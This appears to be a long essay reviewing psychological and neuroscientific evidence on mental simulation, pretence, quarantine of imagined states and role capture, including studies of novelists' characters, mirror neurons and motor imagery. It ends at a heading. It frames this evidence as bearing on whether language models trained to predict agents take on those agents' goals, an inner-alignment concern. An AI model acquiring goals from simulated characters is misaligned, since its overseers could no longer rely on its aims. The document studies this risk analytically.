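# Does simulating another person change the simulator? Human evidence on role capture and what it says about predictors

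## Two theories of how people predict other people

Mental simulation means working out what someone else will think or do by running one's own thinking, feeling or decision-making on pretend inputs. A chess player who asks herself what she would play from the other side of the board is simulating her opponent. Actors, undercover police officers and spirit mediums go much further and take on whole roles, sometimes for years. If the best way to predict an agent is to simulate it, does the simulator take on the agent's goals?

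The question matters to people who work on AI because a language model first learns to predict text that humans wrote. They draw opposing conclusions from the comparison with humans. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an actress does not get drunk by learning to predict every drunk in a bar, though they grant that people predict anger partly by letting some part of themselves be angry. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, so it makes sense to reason about the resulting assistant in human terms.

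The question is simplest for a pure predictor, a system trained only to forecast its data accurately and not rewarded for what its forecasts bring about. Early language models such as GPT-2 came close to this. Developers also train newer models on other tasks, such as solving mathematical problems and giving answers that another model rates highly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argued that predictive models pose the easiest "inner alignment" problem its authors knew of, because prediction is such a simple objective. Inner alignment means getting a system to pursue the objective its developers trained it on. The argument is weaker if predicting agents with goals tends to give the predictor goals too.

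### Running someone else's decision

Suppose a traveller reaches the platform five minutes after her train has left. What will she do, and how will she feel?

Simulation theory is the view that people answer such questions mainly by mental simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017) sets out the steps. The observer first imagines wanting to be in York by noon, and believing that the train has gone and that there may be another. He feeds these imagined wants and beliefs into the process with which he makes his own decisions. The process treats them much as it would treat real ones and produces a decision, such as to look at the departure board and then ring whoever is waiting in York. Because the process is running "off-line", its output does not drive action. Finally, he attributes the decision to the traveller. He works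 out her annoyance in the same way, by imagining the near miss and noticing how he reacts. He needs no general truths about travellers, because he uses his own mind as a model of hers.

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal founded the modern version of the theory in separate 1986 papers, and Alvin Goldman became its most influential defender. Goldman and Gordon disagree about the last step. In Goldman's model, the observer undergoes the simulated state, looks inward to classify it (as a decision, or as annoyance), and then judges that the other person is in a state of that kind, which labels the state as somebody else's. Gordon thinks that people mostly do without the inward look and the explicit judgement. The observer shifts the reference of "I" to the traveller and transforms himself in imagination into her, "as much as actors become the characters they play". He may therefore have no such label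 while he is simulating, which makes it more important to explain what keeps her wishes from becoming his.

Philosophers also dispute what makes a process a simulation. Susan Hurley pointed out that resemblance is not enough. Someone who knew enough about human vision could reason her way to an exact mental picture of what another person is seeing. Her picture would resemble the other person's experience, but she would have derived it from a body of information, which is what the rival theory says people use. Under the encyclopedia's definition, a mental state that simulates another must therefore not only resemble it in significant respects but also come from *reusing* the kind of mechanism that ordinarily produces the original. Heal objected to including mechanisms in the definition because, for all anyone knows, people might have one mechanism for real decisions and another, working on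 the same logic, for imagined ones. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft replied that two mechanisms would be uneconomical, and that there is good reason to think imagined decisions draw on the subject's real beliefs and desires, which would be odd if the mechanisms were separate.

Whether simulating another person can change the simulator depends on how that exchange is resolved. If people predict others with a mechanism isolated from the one that makes their own choices, they could work through other people's motives without affecting how they choose. But if a single mechanism does both, alternating between real and pretend inputs, something has to keep those inputs apart.

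### Applying what one knows about minds

Theory-theory is the view that people understand others by applying knowledge, often tacit, of rough laws about how minds work. One law is that, other things being equal, a person who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will decide to take that action. Another might be that a narrow miss upsets people more than a wide one. If a traveller has just missed her train to York, an observer can use these laws to infer that she will look for the next train and be cross. He reasons about her wish to be in York without having to share it, even in pretence.

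Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued that children build this knowledge as scientists build theories, by collecting evidence and revising hypotheses. Others, including Peter Carruthers, think that much of it is innate. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, for years leading critics of simulation theory, offered the comparison that most people now use to explain the dispute. An engineer who wants to know how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather can calculate it from aerodynamic theory or test a model in a wind tunnel. Simulation theorists add that people who want to predict another mind already have a model, because they can use their own.

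Daniel Dennett thought the difference between simulation and theory was an illusion. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and imagines what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about bridges, so the "simulation" is theory in disguise. He saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman answered that it is different because people resemble one another and do not resemble bridges. When two systems work alike, one can find out what the other will do by running the same process in itself. Frank Jackson objected that the simulator must still assume that people are alike, and that this assumption is a piece of theory. Defenders of simulation reply that the method works as long as people are in fact alike, whether or not anyone knows it. That seems right, but it also limits the method, since a system cannot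 count on simulation to predict something built quite unlike itself.

The example of the traveller doesn't help decide between the theories. It is adapted from an experiment in Kahneman and Tversky's *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), which used flights instead of trains. Two men share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive thirty minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane learns that his flight left on time. Mr. Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Asked who would be more upset, 96% of a sample of students chose Mr. Tees. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that each man judges how close he came to catching his plane by imagining that he had caught it, and that Mr. Tees finds this easier to imagine. The students may have imagined the same thing from his position, or they may have relied on the common knowledge that near misses hurt. Either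 method would give the correct answer, so the debate now focuses on cases where people predict wrongly.

### The argument from error

The two theories predict different mistakes. A simulator starts from his own beliefs and preferences and will attribute them to the other person unless he notices a relevant difference and adjusts for it, so his errors should be egocentric. People often make such errors. Both adults and children over-attribute their own knowledge to people who lack it. In a study by Lee Ross and colleagues, experimenters asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed estimated that 60% of their fellow students would agree too, while those who refused estimated 27%.

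Someone who predicts people by applying a theory, rather than by simulating them, should err in whatever direction the theory is wrong. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, starts from an analogy with everyday physics. Many people who watch a rubber ring shoot off the end of a spiral water slide expect it to keep curving through the air. Their errors all fall on one side because they hold a mistaken theory of motion, whereas errors from a scale model of the slide would scatter around the true answer. Saxe argues that people's errors about minds are one-sided too.

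Saxe's best case against simulation theory comes from an experiment on four-year-olds by Ted Ruffman. A child and an observer sat in front of two dishes, one with red and green beads and one with yellow beads. A bead from the red-and-green dish went under cover into a bag. The child knew that it was green, but the observer did not. When asked what colour the observer thought it was, the children overwhelmingly answered "red". A child who simulated the observer well would have said that he didn't know, and one who mistakenly included her own knowledge would have said "green". Saxe concludes that the children were applying a false generalisation, that ignorant people get things wrong.

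Adults expect other people to be more rational than those people really are, which is why Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment still shocks people, but in certain settings they are too cynical. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how responsible each was for good and bad events in their marriage. Spouses claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but predicted that their partners would claim more for the good events and less for the bad. Simulation theorists usually explain mistakes by saying that the simulation had the wrong inputs. Saxe accepts this explanation when people overestimate what others know, but she thinks it is empty for the other errors unless someone can say why the inputs were wrong in this particular pattern.

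A full reply appeared a decade later, when Short and Riggs (2016) proposed in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* that observers simulate other people's reasoning but leave out their biases, because the observer is calm and the person in the situation is not. In Milgram's study, 26 of 40 participants gave the strongest shock, but 14 Yale students who had read a careful description of the set-up predicted that only 0 to 3% would. On this account, the students left the pull towards obedience out of their simulations because they were reflecting calmly, with no experimenter telling them to continue.

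Short and Riggs treat a second experiment the same way, which Stich and Nichols had used against simulation. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received false feedback about how well they had done. They still believed the feedback to some extent after the experimenters told them it was false. Students who only heard about the study mostly failed to predict this. But people who had watched a session through a one-way mirror also kept believing the discredited feedback about the participant's ability. Short and Riggs say the bias missing from the students' predictions appears when observers are close enough to the situation.

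The proposed explanation for the children is different. To simulate the observer, a child has to suppress her own knowledge that the bead is green. Young children do this crudely, so she is still ignoring "green" when she chooses an answer, which leaves "red".

This last suggestion is a good one. It explains the direction of the error, and it can be tested, because the error should fade as children gain control over what they suppress, whatever they have learned about ignorance. The treatment of adults is less convincing. The people behind the mirror showed the bias themselves, but that is different from predicting it in someone else. Milgram's hidden observers watched the whole thing happen and were still astonished. Short and Riggs can only conjecture that being asked about their marriage stirs people up, and 83% of the students who made predictions about other people's marriages explained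 them with some version of the idea that people say what makes them look good. That idea is a theory, and the students seem to have been using it. An explanation that can cite a difference in feeling after every failed prediction is also hard to refute.

Saxe also has an objection that does not depend on errors. In *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is* (2009), she borrows the example of a man who drives to his gym on a Monday, finds it closed and remembers that it is a national holiday. Anyone can understand that he had forgotten the holiday. But forgetting a holiday doesn't feel like anything, so it is hard to see what an observer would re-create in himself to understand it.

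### Why most people in the field now hold mixed views

Hardly anyone now defends either theory alone. The encyclopedia reported in 2017 that a mixed view had become the consensus, though there was no agreement on what simulation and theory each contribute. Short and Riggs attribute this partly to the long lack of response to Saxe's paper, but there are better reasons for a mixed view. Heal herself confines simulation to transitions that make rational sense. An observer can simulate the step from wanting sushi to ringing the sushi restaurant, but to predict what a drug will do to somebody, he has to know about the drug. Knowledge of the traveller, or of people in general, also helps the observer set up a simulation, because he must decide which of her beliefs differ from his. Saxe allows for a hybrid in which a theory of mind supplies and corrects the inputs, remarking only that it gives up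 the simplicity that had made simulation attractive.

People with Huntington's disease often lose much of their capacity to feel disgust. They also become poor at recognising disgust in faces, although they still see well and know what disgust is. We would expect this if recognising a disgusted face normally involves feeling some disgust. But the same patients can work out from other visual cues that someone is disgusted. Luca Barlassina drew attention to this pattern and took it to favour an account that mixes the two methods, even for this one emotion.

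Stich and Nichols also changed their position. In one section of *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, they argue that simulation comes in so many varieties that it is not useful to ask "who wins?". They later suggested that accurate predictions probably come from simulation and inaccurate ones from something else. Saxe disagrees, arguing that a rough theory survives because it is usually right.

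### How simulation could change the simulator

The debate over errors tends to hide a difference between the two methods that matters for the question about goals. An observer who applies a theory to the late traveller needs only beliefs about what she wants. An observer who simulates her puts a pretend version of her want through the process that makes his own decisions. Her motives might therefore affect his through simulation in a way they could not if he applied a theory. Whether they do depends on decoupling, which means marking the imagined states as pretend or as someone else's, and on quarantine, which means keeping them from mixing with one's own. Egocentric errors are evidence that quarantine fails to keep the observer's own states out of the simulation, but they don't show whether the simulated states also get into his own.

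Carry-over is a change in the simulator's own motives, preferences or conduct that comes from simulating or playing someone else. Momentary carry-over lasts only as long as the simulation, as when the observer grows tense while he imagines the empty platform. Short-lived carry-over continues for minutes, hours or days afterwards, so that he is curt with the next person who speaks to him. Lasting carry-over persists, so that he becomes someone who cares about punctuality as the traveller does. Role capture is a strong form of carry-over in which a role governs a person's conduct outside the setting he adopted it for.

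Speaking for another person can change what comes to mind, but that alone doesn't show carry-over. Kahneman and Tversky gave students a story in which a drugged teenager named Tom drives into another man's car and kills him, and asked them to complete the sentence "If only..." on behalf of one family or the other. Of those who answered for Tom's relatives, 68% undid the accident by removing Tom from the scene, most often by keeping the car keys out of his reach, while only 28% of those who answered for the dead man's relatives mentioned Tom at all. But the students were asked to answer as the relatives, and nobody checked whether their own views of the accident had shifted.

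Four questions help to decide how much any human case is worth as evidence.

1. What did the person simulate? Somebody may run another's wishes through his own decisions, or copy an accent and a walk, or just follow the rules of a job. Only in the first case do the other's motives pass through the process that produces his own.

2. How did anyone measure the change? Self-reports need care. Daryl Bem noticed in the 1960s that people explaining their own actions often made the same errors as observers who had only read about those actions, and he concluded that both were relying on a common theory of why people do things. A performer who says that a part changed him may be reporting a change, or repeating what everyone believes about performers.

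3. Which other causes did the evidence rule out? Roles bring new company, new rewards, fatigue and fear, and any of these can change a person who has simulated nobody.

4. How long did the change last? Only a measurement taken after the person has left the role can separate momentary carry-over from the longer kinds, and only one taken much later can show that a change was lasting.

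## Pretending and inventing characters without believing in them

Children begin to pretend between about eighteen months and two years of age, while they are still learning what ordinary things are. A toddler who pretends a banana is a telephone is also learning about real telephones, partly by watching people talk into them. If he treated his game as the same sort of evidence, he would soon come to think that bananas are telephones.

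Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asked why pretending that a banana is a telephone doesn't distort the pretender's idea of a telephone. He pointed out that a mind that simply linked that idea to the sight of a banana would damage the idea. It would also lose the ability to pretend, because someone who believes bananas are telephones isn't pretending when they talk into one.

His answer was decoupling. The child's mind copies an ordinary representation, such as "this is a banana", and puts the copy in something like quotation marks. A reporter who writes that John said "The king of France is bald" has not claimed that France has a king, because quoting a sentence does not commit the writer to what it implies. In the same way, the copy can change to "this banana is a telephone" while the original stays the same and still guides what the child does with bananas. Any conclusion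 the child draws from a quoted premise also stays in quotation marks. The child can use knowledge of real liquids to work out that pretend tea will spill from an upturned cup, without believing that the real table is wet.

Leslie's quotations also specify who is pretending, as in "I pretend '...'" or "Mother pretends '...'". Quotation protects the child's knowledge from his own games, and it also lets him join in his mother's without learning anything false about bananas. Leslie thought this was an early sign of the ability to understand minds in general.

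### A tea party, step by step

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich propose a separate store that provides much the same protection. They model the mind as a set of boxes, each grouping mental states that function alike, though a box need not be a place in the brain. The Belief Box holds what a person takes to be true, and the Desire Box holds what she wants. A practical reasoning system uses both to produce decisions, which it sends to the systems that control movement.

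They add a Possible World Box to this familiar picture. The box holds descriptions of how things would be under some assumption that the person may neither believe nor want to be true. The inference mechanism that forms real beliefs also works on this box. One part of the mechanism, the UpDater, normally revises old beliefs when a new one conflicts with them, as when a father who thinks his baby is asleep hears her giggling. In pretence, it treats the premise of the game as the new belief. A Script Elaborator fills in what the premise leaves open, such as what the guests are eating.

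Leslie's own tea party with two-year-olds is a good test of the model. The child "fills" two toy cups from an empty bottle. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it, puts it back and asks which cup is empty. The child points to the one the experimenter turned over, though both are empty.

On Nichols and Stich's account, the game starts when "we are going to have a tea party" goes into the child's Possible World Box. Her other beliefs, including what she knows about liquids, go in too, except those the UpDater removes because they clash with the game. Once she has poured, the UpDater removes from this box her belief that the cups are empty. When the experimenter tips one of them, the inference mechanism adds "that cup is empty" to the box. Her Belief Box still contains the truth about both cups, but it gains the conditional belief that if this were a real tea party, that cup would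 be empty and the other one full. She also has a real desire to behave roughly as she would at such a party. Practical reasoning combines this desire with the conditional belief and leads her to point.

The contents of the Possible World Box don't move the child to act by themselves. She acts on them only because she wants to play. Nichols and Stich also asked ten college students to act out scenes in a laboratory. One of them, pretending to hear a burglar in the basement, picked up a real telephone and dialled 911, but made sure that the call did not go through. She wanted to act like a frightened householder without bringing the police. Nichols and Stich contrast their model with one they attribute to Robert Gordon and John Barker, in which a pretend belief is added to the real ones and the pretender carries out whatever decision results. That model would explain why the student dialled,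 but not why she made sure the call would fail.

Students who had acted out restaurant scenes all denied ever confusing them with a real restaurant. This isn't strong evidence, since they were few, knew they were on camera and had played for only a few minutes.

### Wanting what a character wants

Suppose a boy is playing a pirate who wants to sink the navy's ships. The boy doesn't believe there are any ships, and the theories above explain why. But those theories were developed mainly to explain pretend beliefs, and the question about goals concerns the pirate's desire.

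Nichols and Stich treat the pirate's desire as one more fact about the imagined world. The boy's own desire is to behave like such a pirate, and it belongs in his Desire Box with ordinary desires such as wanting lunch. Susanna Schellenberg defends a related view in *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion*. She thinks people who engage with a fiction want to make things true in that fiction, and that these desires differ from others in content but not in kind.

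Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft disagree, as do Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan. They hold that the boy has a separate state, an imaginative desire, which relates to wanting as imagining relates to believing. This fits Currie and Ravenscroft's general view, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that imagination "recreates the mental states of others". The encyclopedia's entry on imagination describes a similar approach, which treats imagining as a "decoupling" operator that can attach to any mental state, including desire. Simulation theory seems to need something like this, because on that theory observers simulate wants as well as beliefs.

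Kind, who has surveyed the dispute, reports that proponents think they need such states to explain why people act in pretence and why fiction moves them. A child absorbed in a game does not seem to be copying a description of a pirate. A playgoer may long for Juliet to wake in time, yet be furious if a director let her. If the longing were an ordinary desire, it would seem to be a desire for a different play. Critics, including Kind and Shannon Spaulding, think ordinary desires can explain these cases. The playgoer wants Juliet to live in the story and also wants to see a tragedy, and such conflicts between desires are not unusual.

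The two views lead to different expectations about carry-over. If the boy has only an ordinary desire to play a pirate, he never wants to sink anything, and no piratical desire remains when he tires of the game. His other desires limit what he does throughout, as they did for the student with the telephone. He could still change through what he does. For example, someone who plays a bully for a month may find that he enjoys it, or pick up habits. Someone who only predicted what the bully would do, without acting it out, would run little risk of such changes.

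If he has an imaginative desire, it works much like a real want, and only decoupling stops it from counting as his. Momentary carry-over would then be normal, and if decoupling failed, he could be left with the real want. Someone sitting still and working out what the pirate will do next would face the same risk, because it would not depend on acting anything out.

Schellenberg also argues that imagining and believing lie on a continuum, and that this explains how people become immersed in a fiction. If she is right, the contrast is less clear, and even an ordinary desire about a fiction may be less safe than it looks. The qualifier "in the fiction" keeps the boy's desire safe only while he treats the fiction as one, and he could gradually stop doing so.

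The telephone call fits the ordinary-desire view better, though a defender of imaginative desires can reply that the student had one but her real desires outweighed it. The dispute is still open. Evidence on whether merely imagining a character's desires changes people's own would help, but the evidence on quarantine is mostly about feelings.

### What gets out

In *On the relation between pretense and belief*, Tamar Szabó Gendler describes quarantine in games like the tea party, where a child who "spills" pretend tea does not expect a wet table. In *Imaginative contagion* she collects exceptions, in which imagining something has effects that one would expect only from perceiving or believing it. Her examples include mental imagery, emotional reactions to fiction and social priming, where thinking about a type of person supposedly makes people behave more like that type. Priming would be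 the most relevant to a question about motives, but many of its best-known experiments have failed to replicate. Martijn Blaauw, replying to Gendler in *Belief and pretense* (2006), argues that contagion should change how philosophers think about imagination and the mechanisms that form beliefs.

Emotion is the clearest case of imagination affecting the person who imagines. Psychologists often produce emotions in the laboratory by asking people to imagine something. Nichols and Stich cite work by David Buss in which men's heart rates rose markedly when they imagined their partner having sex with someone else. They also quote a game between two four-year-olds, in which Val suggests that a monster is coming and Abe refuses to pretend it because "it's too scary". Abe expects a pretend monster to cause real fear. Nichols and Stich's model allows for this, since they suggest that imagined scenes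 have the same format as beliefs and that the systems that produce emotions may therefore respond to both.

Paul Rozin's experiments with sugar show that people can be reluctant to drink something even when they know it is only sugar water. *Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) describes how participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from a commercial packet into two clean bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide, poison". Most were more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle they had labelled as cyanide. In *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, Rozin and two colleagues found some reluctance even when the label read "not sodium cyanide" or "not poison".

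Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, explains such behaviour by a state she calls alief. An alief is automatic, works by association, and combines how a thing looks, a feeling about it and an impulse to act. Visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but they also have an alief along the lines of "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" Gendler thinks that people's beliefs still determine what they sincerely say and how they would bet.

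Rozin and colleagues' later results mostly support her. They asked people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia about spending three hours alone in a brand-new sweater with "CONVICTED MURDERER" printed on the label inside the neck. Of those who rated how they would feel, only 24% were indifferent to the label. Of those who said how much they would pay to avoid wearing the sweater, 69% would pay nothing. But nearly a third said they would pay something, although no money changed hands.

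None of this shows anyone acquiring a new goal. Rozin's participants were not simulating another person, and the label set off a fear of poison they already had. Their neglect of the "not" is more worrying, because decoupling also depends on a qualification, such as "this is pretend" or "this is her wish and not mine". If automatic feelings respond to the word "cyanide" despite the "not", they might also respond to an imagined wish regardless of whose it is. This is only an analogy, but it gives a reason to expect momentary effects even in people who never lose track of what is real.

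Gendler's account of self-deception, as Doggett describes it in *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, involves a deeper failure. A self-deceived person pretends that something is so, often while believing that it isn't, and the pretence largely takes over the role that belief normally plays. If Gendler is right, a pretence can guide much of what someone does without his ever believing it, so role capture would not require a performer to think that he is the character. But this is a philosophical proposal, and the self-deceived person is acting on a story about himself, not on somebody else's wishes.

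### What gets in

Quarantine also fails when the simulator's own mental states enter the simulation, which is how Alvin Goldman explains egocentric errors. Nichols and Stich's model predicts such errors, because the pretender's beliefs enter the imagined world by default and are removed only if the UpDater detects a conflict. Tastes seem to enter in the same way. A student playing a customer at Wendy's ordered a small hamburger with ketchup, and explained afterwards that she always had ketchup. Another, playing a diner in a smart restaurant, refused the wine list because in real life she doesn't like to risk a waiter asking for proof of her age.

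People can override these defaults when they want to. The diner who refused the wine list also invented an allergy to pepper. A man who played a boorish customer said that he would never behave like that, and that "it's fun to not be yourself". So a pretender's own tastes seem to fill the gaps in a role unless she chooses to fill them with something else. This limits how much she could pick up from the character, since many of its preferences were already hers.

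### Characters who disobey

Novelists may spend years with a character, so they are good people to ask whether long acquaintance with imagined wants weakens the quarantine between those wants and their own. Many of them describe something odd. Sara Paretsky needed her detective, V. I. Warshawski, to go to prison in the novel *Hard Time*. She told an interviewer that the character "refused" until Paretsky promised her true love in exchange.

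For *The Illusion of Independent Agency* (2003), Taylor, Hodges and Kohanyi interviewed 50 people who had been writing fiction for at least five years, 17 of whom had published. They asked each writer about one favourite or vivid character, and 92% had at least some sense of the character thinking, speaking or acting independently. That 92% includes 22 writers whose experience the interviewers rated as minimal, 19 as moderate and 5 as extensive. The interviewers also worked up to leading questions, such as whether the writer had ever felt that the character was writing the story. In an earlier pilot, 219 visitors to a website for writers described how they brought characters to life, without any hint of what the researchers were looking for. About a quarter of the methods they gave involved watching the characters or talking with them.

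Taylor and colleagues suggest that pretending becomes automatic with practice, as driving does, until the writer no longer notices doing it. The published writers did score higher, but only marginally. OnFiction's *Research bulletin minds of their own* (2008) claims further support from interviews in the *Paris Review*. Of the 33 distinguished writers who answered a question about whether they made discoveries while writing, 30 said they did. That count covers discoveries of every kind, not only unexpected behaviour by characters.

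The writers scored above the norms on every scale of an empathy questionnaire and averaged 18.5 on a test of dissociation, compared with 7.8 in the general population. Most of the difference in dissociation came from questions about becoming absorbed in things, and the overall dissociation score did not predict how independent a writer's characters seemed.

Foxwell, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2020), in *‘I’ve learned I need to treat my characters like people’*, surveyed guests of the Edinburgh International Book Festival in 2014 and 2018. Of 1,486 people invited to the festival, 181 replied. The survey invitation mentioned writers hearing their characters' voices, so writers who found the idea silly probably ignored it. Of those who replied, 63% said they heard their characters and 61% described them as acting of their own accord. Only 13% described this independence without qualification.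 More often, the characters acted independently only occasionally, or began to do so well into the writing.

Foxwell and colleagues use that timing to improve on Taylor's explanation. They suggest that writers come to predict one particular character automatically, just as people come to anticipate a friend's reactions without working them out. This seems the better account, because a writer with a general skill at pretending would not have to start afresh with each book. It also makes the disobedient character a by-product of successful prediction, because the writer knows what the character would do without any feeling of having decided it.

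None of the writers quoted in either study reports taking on a character's aims, though the researchers didn't ask about this in either study. Most of the reports suggest that writers keep their own aims, since a character can refuse to follow the author's plan only if the author still has one. Paretsky made concessions to a character, but they were about what happened in the book.

Writers who get inside a character are likelier candidates for role capture than those who watch from outside. In the Edinburgh survey, 22% described sharing a character's senses or body, and one of them wrote, "If the character feels something I feel it". Another compared her work to method acting and said she had to be the character before she could hear him or her as a separate person. These writers described shared feelings and a working method. In the most striking example of an effect on a writer's conduct,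 one respondent, almost frozen with terror on a mountain, heard a character's voice giving instructions and encouragement to go on, though getting off the mountain was the writer's own aim.

In the same survey, 37% of writers still experienced their characters after finishing the work, and a few complained that old characters interfered with new books. Foxwell and colleagues also cite a study in which nearly a fifth of readers had experienced fictional characters unbidden when they weren't reading, often as an expectation of what the character would say or think. These reports suggest that people remain able to simulate a character, but not that they come to want what the character wants. The surveys could easily have missed such a change, since they relied on what writers noticed about themselves. A novelist who had slowly come to share her detective's priorities might attribute the change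 to getting older, and nobody compared the writers' preferences before and after a book.

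## Imagined actions and what stops them being carried out

Someone who imagines kicking a ball doesn't usually kick anything. If imagining or watching an action engages parts of the brain that perform it, something has to hold the movement back. Simulation theorists say the imagined decision runs "off-line", but that doesn't explain what stops the movement.

Psychologists use the term inhibitory control for the processes that stop imagined actions from being carried out. Quarantine is a separate safeguard, and either could fail while the other worked. A person might copy a gesture without sharing the other person's wishes if only inhibitory control failed, or come to share those wishes without moving if only quarantine failed.

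### Motor neurons that fall silent

In the 1990s, researchers recorded neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, of macaque monkeys. Some neurons fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it watched a person do so, and the researchers named these mirror neurons. It was not clear why the monkeys kept still while they watched.

Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009), in *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, looked for an explanation in the neurons that carry signals from the ventral premotor cortex towards the spinal cord. They recorded 64 of these neurons in two macaques while an experimenter picked up food between finger and thumb. As the monkey watched, 14 of the neurons fired faster than usual and 17 stopped firing. Most of those 17 fired strongly when the monkey took food for itself. The pattern held when the researchers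 left out sessions in which the monkey's own muscles had been active.

The premotor area supplies only about 4% of the frontal lobe's output to the spinal cord, while the primary motor cortex supplies about half. Some neurons in the primary motor cortex connect directly to those that drive the fingers. In *M1 Corticospinal Mirror Neurons and Their Role in Movement Suppression*, Vigneswaran, Philipp and colleagues (2013) recorded from 132 output neurons in this area. While the monkey watched a person grip an object, 38 of them fired faster and 27 slowed down or stopped, though all 65 fired faster when the monkey made the grip itself. On average, the 38 were less than half as active while the monkey watched as when it gripped the object. Electrodes on up to 11 arm and hand muscles detected no activity during watching. Watching an action therefore affects even the cells that help move the hand,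 but their output is much weaker than during movement.

It is less certain that anything actively held the monkeys back. Kraskov and colleagues only speculated that the neurons' silence helps to withhold movement. They did not think it served to prevent imitation in particular, because adult macaques hardly imitate, and many of the neurons also fell silent when the experimenter mimed a grip without an object. *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex* adds that some output neurons also fire more slowly during real movements, so a drop in total output can't be the whole explanation. It also points out that most of these experiments require the monkey to keep still, so some of the silence may reflect training.

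People show a similar readiness to move. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse through the scalp to the motor cortex and measure the resulting muscle twitch. *Observing Without Acting* reports that in such studies, the pathway from the cortex to the muscles becomes more excitable when people watch someone else act.

### Lifting the wrong finger

Marcel Brass and colleagues devised a way to measure people's tendency to copy movements they see. A participant lifts her index finger when she sees a "1" and her middle finger when she sees a "2". At the same moment, a hand on the screen lifts one of its own fingers, which she is supposed to ignore. In the laboratory experiment in *Mimicry and automatic imitation are not correlated*, people took 426 milliseconds to respond when the hand made the same movement and 473 when it made the other one. Neutral trials took 451, so the matching movement sped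 up responses and the other one slowed them down.

Psychologists call this automatic imitation. Across 226 experiments, the average effect is about 0.95 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The effect is stronger for movements without a goal, and it shows no relation to empathy. Both findings suggest that people copy the movement itself more than any purpose behind it.

Part of the effect comes from position rather than imitation. People respond faster to anything that happens on the same side as their response, and in many versions of the task the matching finger is also on the matching side. *Little evidence for cultural differences in automatic imitation* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by flipping the picture of the hand. Among 4,447 people in 22 countries, a movement on the same side sped up responses by about 44 milliseconds, and a movement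 of the same finger by about 6. These figures support the conclusion in *Automatic Imitation* (Heyes, 2011) that the tendency to copy is real and distinct from the effect of position, but they suggest that the tendency is small.

These participants wanted to lift the correct finger throughout, and they nearly always did. The hand on the screen changed how quickly they did what they intended, without giving them a new intention.

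### Imagining a movement

A simulator may imagine acting as well as watch someone else act. The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod argued that an imagined movement is a real action in every respect except that the person doesn't carry it out. In *Imagining is Not Doing but Involves Specific Motor Commands*, Guillot, Di Rienzo and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence for this view and asked where the motor command stops.

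If the brain blocks the command imperfectly, some of it should reach the muscles. Guillot and colleagues list about twenty studies that found no muscle activity during imagined movement and about as many that found faint activity. Some researchers made inactive muscles a condition of taking part, and electrodes on the skin can miss very small signals, so the findings of no activity are weaker evidence than they seem. When activity appears, it tends to match what the person is imagining. For example, people who imagined lifting a 9 kg dumbbell showed more biceps activity than people who imagined lifting one half as heavy.

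Magnetic pulses give more consistent results. While someone imagines a movement, a pulse produces a larger twitch in the muscles the movement would use, but usually not in others. When people in one experiment imagined bending and straightening an elbow, the twitch in the biceps grew only during the imagined bending. Most studies found no change in spinal reflexes, which suggests that the brain stops the command before it reaches the spinal cord, but a few found stronger reflexes. Guillot and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms probably block the movement, at different levels from the premotor cortex down to the spinal cord.

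They also describe a simpler possibility, that imagining a movement activates the motor system too weakly to move anything, so no brake is needed. *Inhibition in motor imagery* (Rieger, Dahm and Koch, 2016) provides evidence against this. Participants switched between making hand movements and imagining them. After imagining a movement with one hand, they were at a disadvantage if the next movement used the same hand. A brake that takes time to release would explain this, because a weak command alone should not have left the hand harder to use.

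Bach, Frank and Kunde (2022), in *Why motor imagery is not really motoric*, question whether imagining an action needs a motor command. They argue that people plan real actions by imagining the effects they want, such as the cup in the hand, and that this is why imagining and acting look alike. O'Shea and Bek (2024), in *The complex interplay between perception, cognition, and action*, agree that imagined effects matter but doubt that anyone can separate them from the motor processes that bring them about.

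Recent brain studies support a partial overlap between the neural activity of imagining a movement and making it. In *Shared neural representation between motor execution and kinesthetic imagery*, a program learned to identify which of four fingers a person was tapping from scans of the primary motor cortex. When the same people only imagined tapping, it identified the right finger 33% of the time, and 38% in a repeat of the study, compared with 25% expected by chance. *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory*, which pools many brain-imaging studies, finds that brain activity during imagined movement has more in common with activity while holding information in mind than with activity while moving. *Watch, Imagine, Attempt* reports recordings from single neurons in two paralysed people. Watching, imagining and attempting a reach activated shared groups of cells, but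 in a distinct pattern for each. The difference between imagining and doing may therefore lie partly in the pattern of activity, and not only in later inhibition of the movement.

The most direct sign that imagined movements are normally inhibited is a patient who seems to have lost that inhibition. In *The man who executed "imagined" movements*, Schwoebel, Boronat and Branch Coslett (2002) studied a man known as CW, who had damage to the parietal lobes on both sides of his brain. When they asked him to imagine moving his hands, he moved them without intending to or knowing that he had. With his left hand, these movements were more accurate than the ones he made on purpose.

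### What mirror neurons can explain

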